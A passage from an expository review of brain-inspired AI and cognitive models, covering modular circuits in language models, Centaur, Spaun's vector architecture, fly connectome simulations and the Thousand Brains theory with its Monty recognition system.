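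Current models usually reason by writing out intermediate steps in words, while people with severe aphasia can reason without doing so. But *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* reports that people and models match in how much thinking they do when they look for the best explanation of some facts. Xiao, Du and Lin, in *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, found that the internal activity of language models partly matches brain scans of people doing deductive reasoning. Both studies compare outcomes, and the trouble with sentence length and position is a reason to check simpler explanations before concluding that the processes are alike.

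### Separate parts inside one network

A single network could still fit Mahowald and colleagues' account if training had divided it into separate parts. Hanna and colleagues looked for such parts in five language models, using five tests of formal competence and five of functional competence. For each task they found a circuit, the smallest set of components and connections that can do the task when the researchers disrupt everything else.

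Circuits for formal tasks shared little with circuits for functional tasks, as the theory predicts. But the formal circuits also shared little with one another, so the models had no single language network like the one in the brain. The results fit the theory better when the researchers tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task. Formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and functional circuits showed the reverse pattern.

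Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found a much clearer division in six larger models. They used 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning, reasoning about the physical world and reasoning about other people. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated how much each neuron mattered by multiplying the change in its activity between the two problems by its influence on the answer:

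$$\text{importance} \approx (a_{\text{alternative}} - a_{\text{original}}) \times \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's activity and $L$ measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to the other. For each task, the researchers selected the 0.1 percent of neurons that mattered most. On average, tasks from the same domain shared 12.9 percent of these neurons, and tasks from different domains shared 3.0 percent.

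They then ablated the neurons important for one task, replacing their activity with the activity they had on the alternative problem, and measured how much accuracy fell on other tasks.

| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in that domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
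| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

When the researchers disrupted the language neurons, the models made grammatical errors but mostly still reasoned correctly, rather like people with aphasia. When they disrupted the physical-reasoning neurons, the models wrote fluent text but reached wrong conclusions. The older GPT-2 could not do the reasoning tasks, and it separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that the finer division comes with the ability to solve the problems and isn't just a result of differences in vocabulary between the domains.

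Evelina Fedorenko co-wrote both this study and the paper by Mahowald and colleagues. Hanna and colleagues, who had no stake in the prediction, got less favourable results when they tested it. But the two teams used different models, tasks and measures, and the ablations make the larger study difficult to dismiss. The larger study also weakens the idea that brains are divided mainly to save energy by keeping most neurons inactive, because language models are not penalised in training for using many neurons.

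The resemblance to the brain is still loose. In the models, neurons for different domains are mixed within the same layers, and language neurons also appear in the early layers. The brain's divisions are also uncertain. Han and colleagues assign physical reasoning to a separate network, while Mahowald and colleagues list it among the functions of the multiple-demand network. *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a clearer mismatch. Models represented simple equations separately from ordinary language, but a classifier trained on that difference grouped mathematical word problems with language at every layer. In people, word problems still engage the multiple-demand network.

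Mahowald and colleagues were right that training can produce specialised parts, but they were probably too cautious in recommending that engineers build them in. It is still unknown whether a model needs specialised parts. Testing this would require comparing models of equal size and training, some of which the developers had prevented from specialising.

### Centaur

A system can solve the problems that people solve without solving them in the same way. Centaur, the model of human choices from the introduction, is a language model intended to behave like people, including when they choose badly. Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They argue that most theories in psychology cover only one ability. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people choose between risky options but not how they learn or plan.

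The team wrote out 160 psychology experiments as plain text, including more than ten million choices made by over 60,000 participants. They then created Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened so far in the experiment. Centaur outperformed specialised psychological models in almost every experiment, and it also outperformed the original Llama. It generalised to some experiments that the team had left out of its training.

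Critics object that these scores don't show that Centaur thinks like a person. It can sometimes predict choices without information about the task. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues also tested its short-term memory and found that it could repeat as many as 256 digits, while people can usually repeat about seven. A model of the human mind should have human limits, but Centaur still had the memory of a language model. Bowers has criticized vision networks on similar grounds.

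One reply is that Centaur can help researchers find theories without being one. Binz and colleagues used it this way on an experiment in which people chose between products using ratings from several experts. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted but a simple model of the task missed, then revised the simple model to cover them. The revised model predicted choices about as well as Centaur did, and a reader could still understand it. This answers the objection that a large black box can't contribute to explanation, but it doesn't address the memory test, which suggests that researchers should trust Centaur only on tasks close to those it was trained on.

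## Spaun and the simulation of whole brains

Centaur predicts people's choices in a wide range of psychology experiments, but nothing in it corresponds to a part of the brain. Spaun performs far fewer tasks, but its simulated neurons are grouped into areas modelled on those of the brain. Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo in Canada built it to show that one set of neural mechanisms can handle many kinds of task and switch between them. In *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain*, Eliasmith, Stewart and colleagues (2012) presented it as an alternative to simulations that start from anatomy, which reproduce a brain's cells and connections in detail but leave open what behaviour will result.

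### Eight tasks for one model

Spaun has 2.5 million simulated neurons that communicate by spikes. Its only input is a sequence of 28-by-28-pixel images of characters, and it responds only by moving a simulated arm, which has mass and length, to draw its answers. The letter A followed by a digit indicates which of eight tasks comes next, and the designers do not change the model between tasks.

| Task | Example input | Correct response |
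|---|---|---|
| Copy drawing | A handwritten 4 | A 4 in the same handwriting |
| Image recognition | A handwritten 3 | A 3 in Spaun's own handwriting |
| Reinforcement learning | Repeated choices among three options | The option that currently pays most often |
| Serial working memory | 3 2 4 3 5 | 3 2 4 3 5 |
| Counting | Start at 3 and count 2 | 5 |
| Question answering | In the list 4 3 8 6, what is in position 4? | 6 |
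| Rapid variable creation | 0 0 7 4 becomes 7 4, and 0 0 2 4 becomes 2 4. What does 0 0 1 4 become? | 1 4 |
| Fluid reasoning | 1 2 3, then 5 6 7, then 3 4 and a gap | 5 |

The group compared Spaun with people on several tasks. People remember the first and last items of a list best, and Spaun's recall shows the same pattern. To imitate a group of participants, the researchers ran 40 copies of the model with different random neurons. Of 22 human averages, 17 fell within the copies' confidence intervals. In the counting task, Spaun took about 419 milliseconds per step, within the range measured in people counting silently, and its times varied more on longer counts, as people's do. It recognised 94 percent of handwritten digits, compared with about 98 percent for people.

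The comparison for fluid reasoning is weaker. People get 89 percent right on the matching items of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard intelligence test, and the paper reports 88 percent for Spaun. But people choose from eight possible answers, while Spaun has to write its own, and its actual score was 75 percent, according to the paper's supplement. The researchers got 88 percent by assuming that on its errors Spaun would have narrowed the eight answers to two and guessed correctly half the time. Guessing among all eight would have given it 78 percent. The recall result is more convincing because the same memory design had already reproduced human results in seven different experiments with only two fitted parameters.

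### How neurons can hold a vector

Spaun's designers treat the activity of a group of neurons as representing a vector, or list of numbers. Each neuron has a preferred direction and fires fastest when the vector points that way. In the simplest case, the vector is a single number $x$ between −1 and 1, and the group has two neurons. One fires at $50 + 50x$ spikes per second and the other at $50 - 50x$. If $x$ is 0.4, they fire at 70 and 30. A receiving group can recover $x$ by multiplying the first rate by 0.01 and the second by −0.01 and adding the results: 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With multipliers of 0.02 and −0.02, the result is 0.8, so the connections have doubled the number.

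With more neurons, connections can also compute functions such as squares and products. The designers choose the function $f$ and let a computer find the multipliers $d_i$ that make the error as small as possible:

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\int \Big[f(x) - \sum_i a_i(x)\,d_i\Big]^2 dx$$

Here $a_i(x)$ is the activity of neuron $i$ when the group represents $x$. The sending neuron's multiplier and the receiving neuron's preferred direction then determine the strength of each connection. According to the supplement, this calculation replaces the learning used in most other methods.

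Eliasmith calls many of Spaun's vectors semantic pointers, which are compressed versions of richer information. The visual part reduces the 784 pixels of an image to 50 numbers. He calls the vectors semantic because similar images give similar vectors. They resemble pointers in computing, which are short addresses for larger pieces of data, because they stand in for the full image when they move between areas.

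### Binding vectors together

Adding vectors is not enough to represent a structure. The sum of the vectors for "blue", "circle", "red" and "square" would be the same whichever shape was blue. Stewart, Choo and Eliasmith (2010), in *Symbolic Reasoning in Spiking Neurons*, used an operation called circular convolution to bind each colour to its shape before adding. For two vectors $a$ and $b$ of length $n$, numbered from 0, each entry of the result is

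$$c_k = \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} a_j\, b_{(k-j) \bmod n}$$

where "mod $n$" means that the position wraps around from the start of the vector to its end. Binding (1, 0, 2) with (0, 1, 0) gives:

- first entry: 1×0 + 0×0 + 2×1 = 2
- second entry: 1×1 + 0×0 + 2×0 = 1
- third entry: 1×0 + 0×1 + 2×0 = 0

The result, (2, 1, 0), is as long as each of the originals. Convolving it with an inverse of (0, 1, 0) undoes the binding. Keeping the first number of (0, 1, 0) and reversing the order of the rest gives this inverse, (0, 0, 1), and convolving (2, 1, 0) with it returns (1, 0, 2).

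Spaun stores a list by binding each item to a vector for its position and adding the results. If (0, 1, 0) stands for the first position, binding it with itself gives (0, 0, 1) for the second. If the first item is (1, 0, 2) and the second is (0, 1, 1), the bound pairs are (2, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and the stored memory is their sum, (3, 2, 0). Convolving this memory with the inverse of the first position gives (2, 0, 3), which differs slightly from the first item because the second item adds noise. Its cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, is 0.99 with the first item and 0.59 with the second, so the model can still identify the right one. Each further item adds noise, which is one source of errors on longer lists.

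Experimenters could test whether the brain uses this design. Other theories of working memory put each item in its own slot, and the supplement shows that the two designs predict different changes in neural activity as a list grows.

### Choosing the next step

To make use of its ability to hold lists and compute functions, Spaun must decide which operation to perform next. It uses a model of the basal ganglia to make this decision, a group of areas beneath the cortex that many neuroscientists believe select actions. The output neurons of the basal ganglia inhibit other areas by default, and an action is selected when the neurons blocking it stop firing.

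*Biological cognition*, a draft chapter of Eliasmith's book on Spaun's architecture, explains the mechanism with three possible actions valued at 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5. One pathway inhibits each action's output neurons in proportion to that action's value. Another excites all the output neurons equally, by half the sum of the values, which is 0.8. Subtracting each value from 0.8 leaves outputs of 0.5, 0 and 0.3. Only the action with zero output, the best one, goes ahead. This simple circuit works for these values but would fail if all three were low or several were high, so the full model has a further area that adjusts the excitation.

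The actions can be mental steps. Stewart and colleagues gave a smaller model 25 rules for reciting the alphabet, such as "if working memory contains A, set it to B". The connections into the basal ganglia compute each rule's value, which is how well its condition matches the current contents of memory. The winning rule puts B into memory, which makes the next rule win. The model's delays come from measured properties of synapses. The draft chapter predicts that a choice takes about 14 milliseconds when the values differ greatly and about 38 when they are close. In rats, the output neurons stop firing 14 to 17 milliseconds after a similar input.

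In Spaun, the same mechanism sends incoming digits to working memory and, when a question mark appears, sends the stored list to the areas that control the arm.

### How general Spaun is

Spaun uses the same parts for different tasks. Adding the fluid reasoning task required only about 900 extra neurons, because the model already had the memory and comparison circuits it needed. This supports the claim that a fixed set of circuits can serve many purposes if something controls the flow of information between them. Many models in psychology cover only one task each, so they don't need to switch circuits between tasks.

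But the designers supplied most of what the model can do. They trained the visual part on images, calculated most of the other connections, and wrote the rules for each task. Connection strengths change during operation only in the reinforcement learning task. In the two tasks that involve finding a pattern, Spaun infers the rule from the examples and holds it as activity, but the patterns are of a kind the designers had planned for. Eliasmith and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't learn completely new tasks, that its concepts hardly extend beyond the digits 0 to 9, and that it doesn't explain how a brain develops. Spaun is therefore evidence about how a brain might organise abilities it already has, but provides little evidence about how a brain acquires them.

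The spiking neurons contribute less to Spaun's abilities than to its timing and mistakes. An ordinary computer can do the same vector algebra without them, and the supplement uses this method for its prediction about working memory. The closest the group came to an ablation was in earlier models, where moving the synapses' time constants outside the range measured in real brains removed the match with the brain's timing. That result supports the account at the level of implementation, the lowest of Marr's levels. The neurons also made the model slow to run, at about two and a half hours of computing for each simulated second.

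A later version partly addresses the objection about fixed tasks. *Spaun 2.0* (Choo, 2018) describes a model with about 6.6 million neurons that performs 12 tasks, and can process colour images and adjust to unfamiliar forces on its arm. It can also follow instructions. In a 2023 talk, *How to build a brain*, Eliasmith showed it inferring from two examples that a pattern meant adding two, answering a question about a list, and then applying the pattern to that list. Users can combine such steps in ways the designers never tried, but only with instructions the designers defined. Eliasmith called this the most sophisticated demonstration he showed, but said the model was still much simpler than a real brain.

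Recent work has used the vector methods without Spaun. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025) applies them to visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. *A Spiking Neural Model of the Mental Lexicon* (2026) uses semantic pointers to model how people store and find words. To record that a word is associated with a handle, for instance, the model binds the vector for "associated with" to the vector for a handle and adds the result to the word's vector. Words with shared associations therefore end up with similar vectors. The paper leaves open how closely these similarities match people's judgements.

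### Starting from anatomy

Henry Markram launched the Blue Brain Project at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne in 2005 to simulate brain tissue from measurements of real cells. In 2015 his team published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a piece of rat cortex roughly the size of a grain of sand. They had recorded and traced only a sample of the cells, and used statistical rules to fill in the rest and to place about 37 million synapses. The simulation reproduced several patterns of activity seen in living tissue, though the team had not built them in. It performed no task, since the simulated tissue had no senses or body.

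Markram said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union made this ambition part of the Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about 600 million euros. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its management and narrow approach. The project replaced its leadership and turned towards shared data, software and computing facilities for neuroscience, and it ended without simulating a human brain.

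Dharmendra Modha's Cognitive Computation Project at IBM focused on scale. In 2009 it simulated more than a billion neurons, about as many as in a cat's cortex, though much more slowly than real time. Markram publicly dismissed the description "cat-scale" because the simulated neurons were so simple. The simulation also did not reproduce any of a cat's behavior. Modha's group went on to design neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons.

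Eliasmith and colleagues' main complaint about large simulations was that reproducing a complex brain does not explain how its activity produces behaviour. This is a fair objection to claims about cognition, but less so to Blue Brain's other purpose of studying how the properties of cells affect the activity of tissue, for which Spaun's simplified neurons are poorly suited.

### The fruit fly's wiring diagram

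Researchers have predicted behaviour from anatomy more successfully in the fruit fly, because they have mapped its entire nervous system. Such a map, called a connectome, records which neurons connect and by how many synapses. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a working model built from a connectome of the fly's brain. In every model neuron, incoming spikes raise or lower the voltage, the voltage leaks back towards its resting value, and the neuron fires if the voltage reaches a threshold. The number of synapses sets the strength of each connection, and the predicted chemical transmitter determines whether the connection excites or inhibits.

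The model's only free parameter was the effect of a single synapse. Shiu and colleagues set it so that a sugar signal activated the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. The model then predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments in flies confirmed most of the predictions. Nobody had trained the model on behaviour, so its predictions came from the wiring.

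Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, applied the same rule and parameters to a newer connectome that includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. They stimulated 15 pathways whose role in behaviour was already known, and seven met the success criteria they had set in advance. They also ran a control network in which every neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners.

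Pathways generally worked if they supplied at least about 2 percent of the target neuron's input synapses, partly because, with these parameters, a resting neuron fires only if about 160 synapses excite it at the same moment. The giant fibre, a neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump, has just 13 synapses onto the motor neuron for the jump, and its spikes had no effect on that neuron in the model. In living flies, electrical junctions also join the two neurons, but the connectome doesn't record them. When the researchers added the equivalent of 208 synapses on each side, the motor neuron fired every time the giant fibre did.

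They then connected the network to a simulated body and placed it in arenas with odour sources behind walls. The fly reached 95 percent of the sources, while the rewired network reached 18 percent. They also let a dopamine signal weaken certain synapses in the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about smells, and the fly learned to avoid an odour it had previously approached. But in the unaltered network, it learned to avoid the odour even when the dopamine signal arrived without the odour. About 68 percent of the cells that encode odours responded to any given smell, compared with 5 to 10 percent in real flies, and most of them stayed active with no smell present. The learning became specific to the odour only after the researchers reduced one class of synapse to 15 percent of its strength.

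### What the wiring contributes

The navigation result is not a clean test of the wiring, because a hand-written rule connects the network to the legs. The rule compares the odour on the two sides of the fly and computes the turn, while the network supplies one number for how attractive the odour is. *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) rebuilt the system to measure each part's contribution. The rebuilt fly reached 22.8 of 32 sources, fewer than the 30.25 in the original. With the rule switched off, it reached 1.9, no better than a random walk. With the number fixed at +1, the fly reached 23.5 sources with the intact network, 22.9 with the rewired one and 24.8 with one that lacked the mushroom body.

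Minnick and colleagues had seen the same thing in a smaller arena, where setting the number by hand restored the approach in both damaged networks. They say their experiments don't show that the connectome computes the turn. The remaining, narrower finding is that the real wiring gives an odour a strongly positive value and random wiring does not. The case shows why an ablation has to cover the engineered parts around a brain model as well as the model itself.

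Muñoz Arias also ran the connectomes of a female and a male fly in simulated bodies, replacing the muscles with different motors and artificial muscles. Several functions came from the wiring alone. Sugar made both flies extend the proboscis, and pushing a leg joint activated the neurons that resist the push. This reflex survived 39 of 40 changes to the muscles. Shuffling the partners of neurons within each cell type left the feeding response intact, but shuffling the numbers of synapses nearly abolished it. So the model needs data on which cell types connect and how strongly, while the exact partners of each neuron seem to matter less, at least for feeding.

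Neither connectome could make the simulated fly stand up, walk on six legs or fly stably. In free flight, the fly tipped over within 28 to 245 milliseconds. Muñoz Arias had to add separate controllers that signals from the connectome could steer. The connectomes may lack the relevant information, since they omit electrical junctions, chemicals that change how neurons respond, and the true strength of each synapse. The simulated body may also differ from a real one in ways that make balance harder.

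Training a controller can make the body move well, but it is then hard to tell what the wiring contributes. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes an artificial network that learned to walk and fly in a detailed fly body by imitating the paths of real flies, without a connectome. In another experiment, researchers trained a decoder between a worm's connectome and a fly's body, and the body walked like a fly. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the fly's own connectome into the controller. Comparing such a system with a rewired network given the same training helps separate the effect of the wiring from that of the training.

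### From fly to mouse

A mouse's brain has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as a fly's. Nobody has mapped them all at the level of synapses. The largest detailed map, published in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. That November, a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions simulated the whole mouse cortex on a supercomputer, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. They had to estimate most of the wiring from samples and general rules, as Blue Brain had.

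The Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) predicts that scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years, and that human brain emulation might happen within our lifetime. The fly is the best available test of the first forecast. Scientists already have the computing power and a complete map for the fly, yet its simulated legs don't coordinate, which suggests that these two things will not be enough. For a simulation built from anatomy, measuring the strength of synapses and the electrical junctions may matter more than adding neurons. Foundation models of neural activity avoid the need for these measurements by learning from recorded responses, but they don't show which connections produce the activity they predict.

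## The Thousand Brains theory and the Monty system

The Thousand Brains theory starts from the observation that the neocortex looks much the same wherever anatomists examine it. Jeff Hawkins and colleagues take this as a sign that every part of it does the same job. They claim that each small patch learns complete models of objects by combining what a sensor detects with how the sensor moves, and that the patches then jointly identify the object.

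Hawkins co-founded Palm and Handspring, and in 2005 he founded Numenta, where the theory was developed, according to The Jim Rutt Show's *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*. He later set up the non-profit Thousand Brains Project to build AI based on the theory, and the project's first working system is Monty.

### A complete model in every column

The idea of a repeated unit comes from the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who found in the 1950s that neurons stacked above one another in a cat's cortex respond to the same patch of the body. He later proposed that the neocortex consists of many copies of one such stack, the cortical column. In *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0*, Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025) put a column's width at 300 to 600 micrometres.

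Suppose someone closes their eyes and feels a mug with one fingertip. The finger meets a smooth wall, then an edge, then a narrow curved bar. Many objects have such parts, and only their arrangement identifies the mug. The theory therefore gives each column two inputs, the sensed feature and the movement of the sensor. The column uses the movement to keep updating the sensor's location in a reference frame, a coordinate system attached to the object, and stores each feature at its location. In the proposed circuit, cells in layer 6 represent the location and cells in layer 4 represent the feature. Cells in layer 3 represent the object, so their activity stays the same as the finger moves.

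Hawkins and colleagues based the theory's location signal on grid cells, which Edvard and May-Britt Moser's group described in 2005 in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. A grid cell fires at regularly spaced places as a rat walks around a room, and many such cells together track where the rat is. Hawkins and colleagues propose that similar cells in every column track where on an object a patch of skin or retina is sensing. Their main argument is that evolution is more likely to have reused such a complicated mechanism than to have produced a second one.

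Many columns learn the same mug, hence the theory's name. A finger on the rim could be touching a mug, a bowl or a glass, and a finger on the handle could be touching a mug, a jug or a saucepan. Only the mug fits both touches, and long-range connections between columns would let them reach this conclusion at once, a process that Hawkins and colleagues call voting. Voting would explain why people can often recognise an object with one grasp but need several touches with a single finger.

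The 2025 version of the theory adds two mechanisms. Hawkins and colleagues propose that the thalamus, which passes sensory signals to the cortex, rotates features and movements to match the object's reference frame. This could explain why people can easily read with their heads tilted, even though the letters reach the retina rotated. They also propose that the brain represents an object made of other objects, such as a mug with a logo, by using a lower region for the logo and a higher one for the mug, with connections linking the two location by location. Storing one position, angle and size for the whole logo would be simpler, but it would fail for a logo that bends halfway along.

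### What neuroscience supports

| Part of the theory | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Neurons in a column respond to the same sensory patch | Well established in sensory areas |
| Every region of the neocortex sends signals to movement centres | True as far as anatomists know |
| Signals about movement reach the primary visual cortex | Found in mice |
| Activity like that of grid cells occurs in the neocortex | Several indirect findings |
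| Every column has such cells in layer 6 | Conjecture |
| Columns vote | The connections exist, but their function is conjecture |
| The thalamus rotates features | Conjecture, though some of its cells receive the several inputs it would require |
| Every column learns whole objects | Conjecture, and disputed |

In the Numenta forum thread *Is Thousand Brains Theory wrong?*, Hawkins told a critic that researchers had already found grid cells in prefrontal, visual and somatosensory cortex, and would find them everywhere. The 2025 paper is more cautious and says there is "no conclusive evidence" of object-centred reference frames in all columns or of grid cells in layer 6 that provide them. The closest finding it cites is a grid-like signal in human parietal cortex that encoded the positions of coloured circles within a larger object.

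The argument for reference frames in every column rests largely on logic. People notice at once if a finger moving over a familiar mug meets something unexpected, so the brain must predict each sensation, and it can't do that without tracking the finger's location on the mug. This is convincing for the brain as a whole but much weaker for single columns, because a few specialised regions could track the location and send predictions to the rest. Hawkins and colleagues also say that the absence of grid-like cells in the cortex would not refute their main claims, so the search for such cells could support the theory but not refute those claims.

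A better test uses border ownership cells, neurons in the early visual cortex that respond to an edge only when the object lies on a particular side of it. The theory predicts that such a cell will keep firing when a familiar object rotates, even though the rotation changes the edge's angle on the retina. An experiment with squares gave some support, but squares are a limited test because they look the same after a quarter turn.

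The neuroscientists Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed fifty years of research on the cortical column in 2005 and concluded that it had failed as a unifying principle and might have no function. Their main example was the columns in visual cortex that respond more strongly to one eye. Some species have them and others don't, with no known difference in what the animals can see, and they vary greatly even among members of one species. A defender can reply that the circuit through the layers of the cortex may repeat even where columns have no clear borders.

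But the layers also vary across the cortex, and *Exploring the fundamental principles of the cerebral cortex*, a post on the Thousand Brains Project's forum, describes a gradual change from sensory areas with a thick layer 4 to motor areas with almost none. The post treats this variation as one mechanism with different settings. In the theory, however, the cortex pairs features with locations in layer 4, so in motor areas the pairing would have to happen somewhere else.

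The claim that even primary sensory areas represent whole objects also conflicts with the standard account of vision, in which only later areas do. Hawkins and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers decoded complex objects from activity in early sensory areas. Other researchers often attribute such signals to feedback from higher areas, and the experiments so far don't rule that out in every case.

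### How Monty recognises an object

*The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes the design of Monty, named after Mountcastle, which keeps the theory's principles but departs from biology wherever that is convenient. Monty has no spiking neurons or grid cells, and it stores objects as points in ordinary three-dimensional coordinates. Experiments with Monty can therefore show that the proposed algorithm works, but not that columns use it.

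A learning module plays the role of a column. Recognition with one module takes five steps:

1. A simulated camera zooms in on a patch of the object's surface, 64 by 64 pixels, with colour and depth. Software reduces the patch to a description of its central point: its location, the directions in which the surface faces and curves, the amount of curvature, and the colour.
2. During learning, Monty receives the object's name and orientation. It moves over the surface and stores these descriptions at their locations in the object's reference frame.
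3. During recognition, it starts from the first patch and builds a list of hypotheses. Each consists of an object, a rotation, a location on that object and an evidence score. For every stored point, Monty calculates the rotation that would make the stored surface line up with the sensed one, so it can consider poses it has never seen.
4. The camera moves, and Monty updates the location in each hypothesis. It then compares the new patch with the points stored near that location and raises or lowers the evidence.
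5. Monty stops when one hypothesis leads all the others by a set margin, or after 500 steps.

For a movement $v$ and a hypothesised rotation $R$, the update in step 4 is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{old}} + R^{-1}v$$

Suppose the camera moves 4 centimetres to the right. If the mug is upright, the camera has moved across its side, but if the mug has tipped over with its top to the left, the camera has moved towards its base. The two hypotheses predict different surfaces at the new position, so the next patch will usually favour one of them.

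A mismatch in surface orientation can lower the evidence, but a mismatch in colour can't. Monty's bias toward shape over texture, which standard vision networks lack, is therefore a design choice. If several poses still fit equally well however long Monty explores, as with a plain can turned about its axis, it reports them all as symmetric.

When there are several modules, each sends its hypotheses to the others, corrected for the distance between their sensors. If one module's sensor is a finger on the mug's rim, the module can calculate where on the mug a second finger should be. Its vote counts only if one of the second module's hypotheses places the second finger near that location, so it isn't enough for both modules to have detected something mug-like.

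The sensor's path can also be deliberate. If the leading hypothesis is a mug and the runner-up is a soup can, Monty lays one stored model over the other in their supposed poses. For each point on the mug, it finds the distance to the nearest point on the can, and it chooses the point where this distance is largest:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \, \min_j \, \lVert x_i^{\text{mug}} - x_j^{\text{can}} \rVert$$

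A point on the mug's wall might be 2 millimetres from the can, while a point on the handle might be 30 millimetres away. Monty therefore moves the sensor to where the handle should be. It can tell the two objects apart much faster by looking there than by looking at more of the wall.

### The test on 77 household objects

In *Thousand-Brains Systems*, Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) tested Monty in simulation on the YCB set, a standard collection of 77 household objects. Monty learned each object from 14 orientations, corresponding to the faces and corners of a cube.

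| Test condition | Objects identified | Median rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Orientations from training | 98.6% | 0° |
| The same, with sensor noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New random orientations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New orientations and noise | 88.1% | 6° |
| New orientations, noise and every surface the same blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The rotation errors cover only objects that Monty identified correctly, and for symmetric objects they use the reported pose closest to the true one. The last row shows that Monty recognises most objects by shape but needs colour for some. Guessing would score 1.3 percent.

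The noise included random errors in location with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres. These errors don't build up over a long path, because Monty calculates each movement as the difference between two sensed locations, so the errors in between cancel and only those at the start and end remain. A real robot's estimate of its own position can also drift, which this test doesn't cover.

The deliberate movements helped little. With a sensor that followed the surface like a finger, they raised accuracy from 95.6 to 96.4 percent and cut the median number of steps from 30 to 28. A simple rule for following ridges and rims, which uses no stored models, had already made recognition faster and more reliable than random movement. However, the finger-like sensor could also reach the far side of an object, which the randomly moving camera could not, so the rule may explain only part of that improvement.

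Adding modules that vote made recognition much faster at about the same accuracy. Part of this gain may come from the stopping rule. Monty stopped as soon as two modules were confident, however many there were, and two out of eight will usually become confident sooner than two out of two, even without voting. Running the same number of modules with voting switched off would show how much voting contributes.

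### Is the comparison with vision transformers fair?

Leadholm and colleagues also compared Monty with vision transformers trained on the same objects and orientations. After one view of each object, Monty identified about 50 percent of them in new poses, against about 30 percent for a transformer trained from scratch. After eight views, Monty reached 88 percent. A transformer pretrained on 14 million photographs identified objects about as well but was worse at judging their rotation. Monty's rotation estimates weren't very accurate at that stage, with a mean error of 46 degrees.

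The transformers received depth too, as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue, and their images likewise showed each object alone on a black background. But the pretrained transformer's earlier training had not included depth, so it had to learn to use the new channel from about a thousand images. Monty is built to turn depth directly into points in space and calculate rotations from them. It also had the exact position of every patch, and a wider view helped it find the object at the start. To keep the data equal, the team trained the transformers without the usual altered copies of each image, a standard remedy for small data sets. But they restricted Monty too, by fixing its viewpoint and switching off its deliberate movements.

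It would be fairer to compare Monty with a method that also starts with three-dimensional geometry. Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge that Monty resembles particle filters, which robots use to locate themselves on a map by keeping many guesses and reweighting them after each movement. Roboticists had already used this approach to recognise objects, without any theory of the cortex. Monty's results are good evidence for combining movement with built-in geometry, but until someone compares Monty with such a method on equal terms, they give little indication of whether the idea of columns contributed anything.

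In the continual learning test, the systems learned the 77 objects one at a time. Monty lost little accuracy on earlier objects, while the pretrained transformer showed catastrophic forgetting. The transformer's forgetting was predictable, because it had neither replay nor any protection for old weights. Monty stores each object in a separate reference frame, so learning a new object does not change the models of old ones. However, its search gets longer with every object it learns. Leadholm and colleagues expect that merging similar models will solve this, but merged objects would share a model, and sharing causes interference in ordinary networks. Their best evidence against this concern is an earlier model with reference frames and a fixed capacity, which also resisted forgetting.

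Training the transformer from scratch took about 34,000 times as many arithmetic operations as training Monty. For the pretrained transformer the ratio was 528 million, but nearly all of those operations were for pretraining, which taught the network over 21,000 categories. The further training on the 77 objects used a third as many passes through the data as training from scratch, so it took roughly 11,000 times as many operations as training Monty. This supports the claim that storing points directly takes little computation when learning the shapes of a few objects.

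### Compositional objects, robots and motion

The project has since worked mainly on objects made of parts and on making Monty usable outside its original simulator. In the project's *Modeling and Evaluating Compositional Object Representations* (2025), the team discussed how to test the work on objects made of parts and considered Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, as a possible data set. The project's *Q2 Roadmap and Q1 Review* (2026) reports improved modelling of composition, a prototype that runs in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and software for ultrasound. It also lists burst sampling, which adds new hypotheses when the evidence for the best one stops growing. But the theory paper, revised in August 2026, still describes compositional learning as untested in a computational model.

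Work on robots is also at an early stage. The Thousand Brains Project's *The Legend of Monty* (2025), a talk on the system's history, covers real-world testing and a robot hackathon, but the published accuracy measurements come from simulation.

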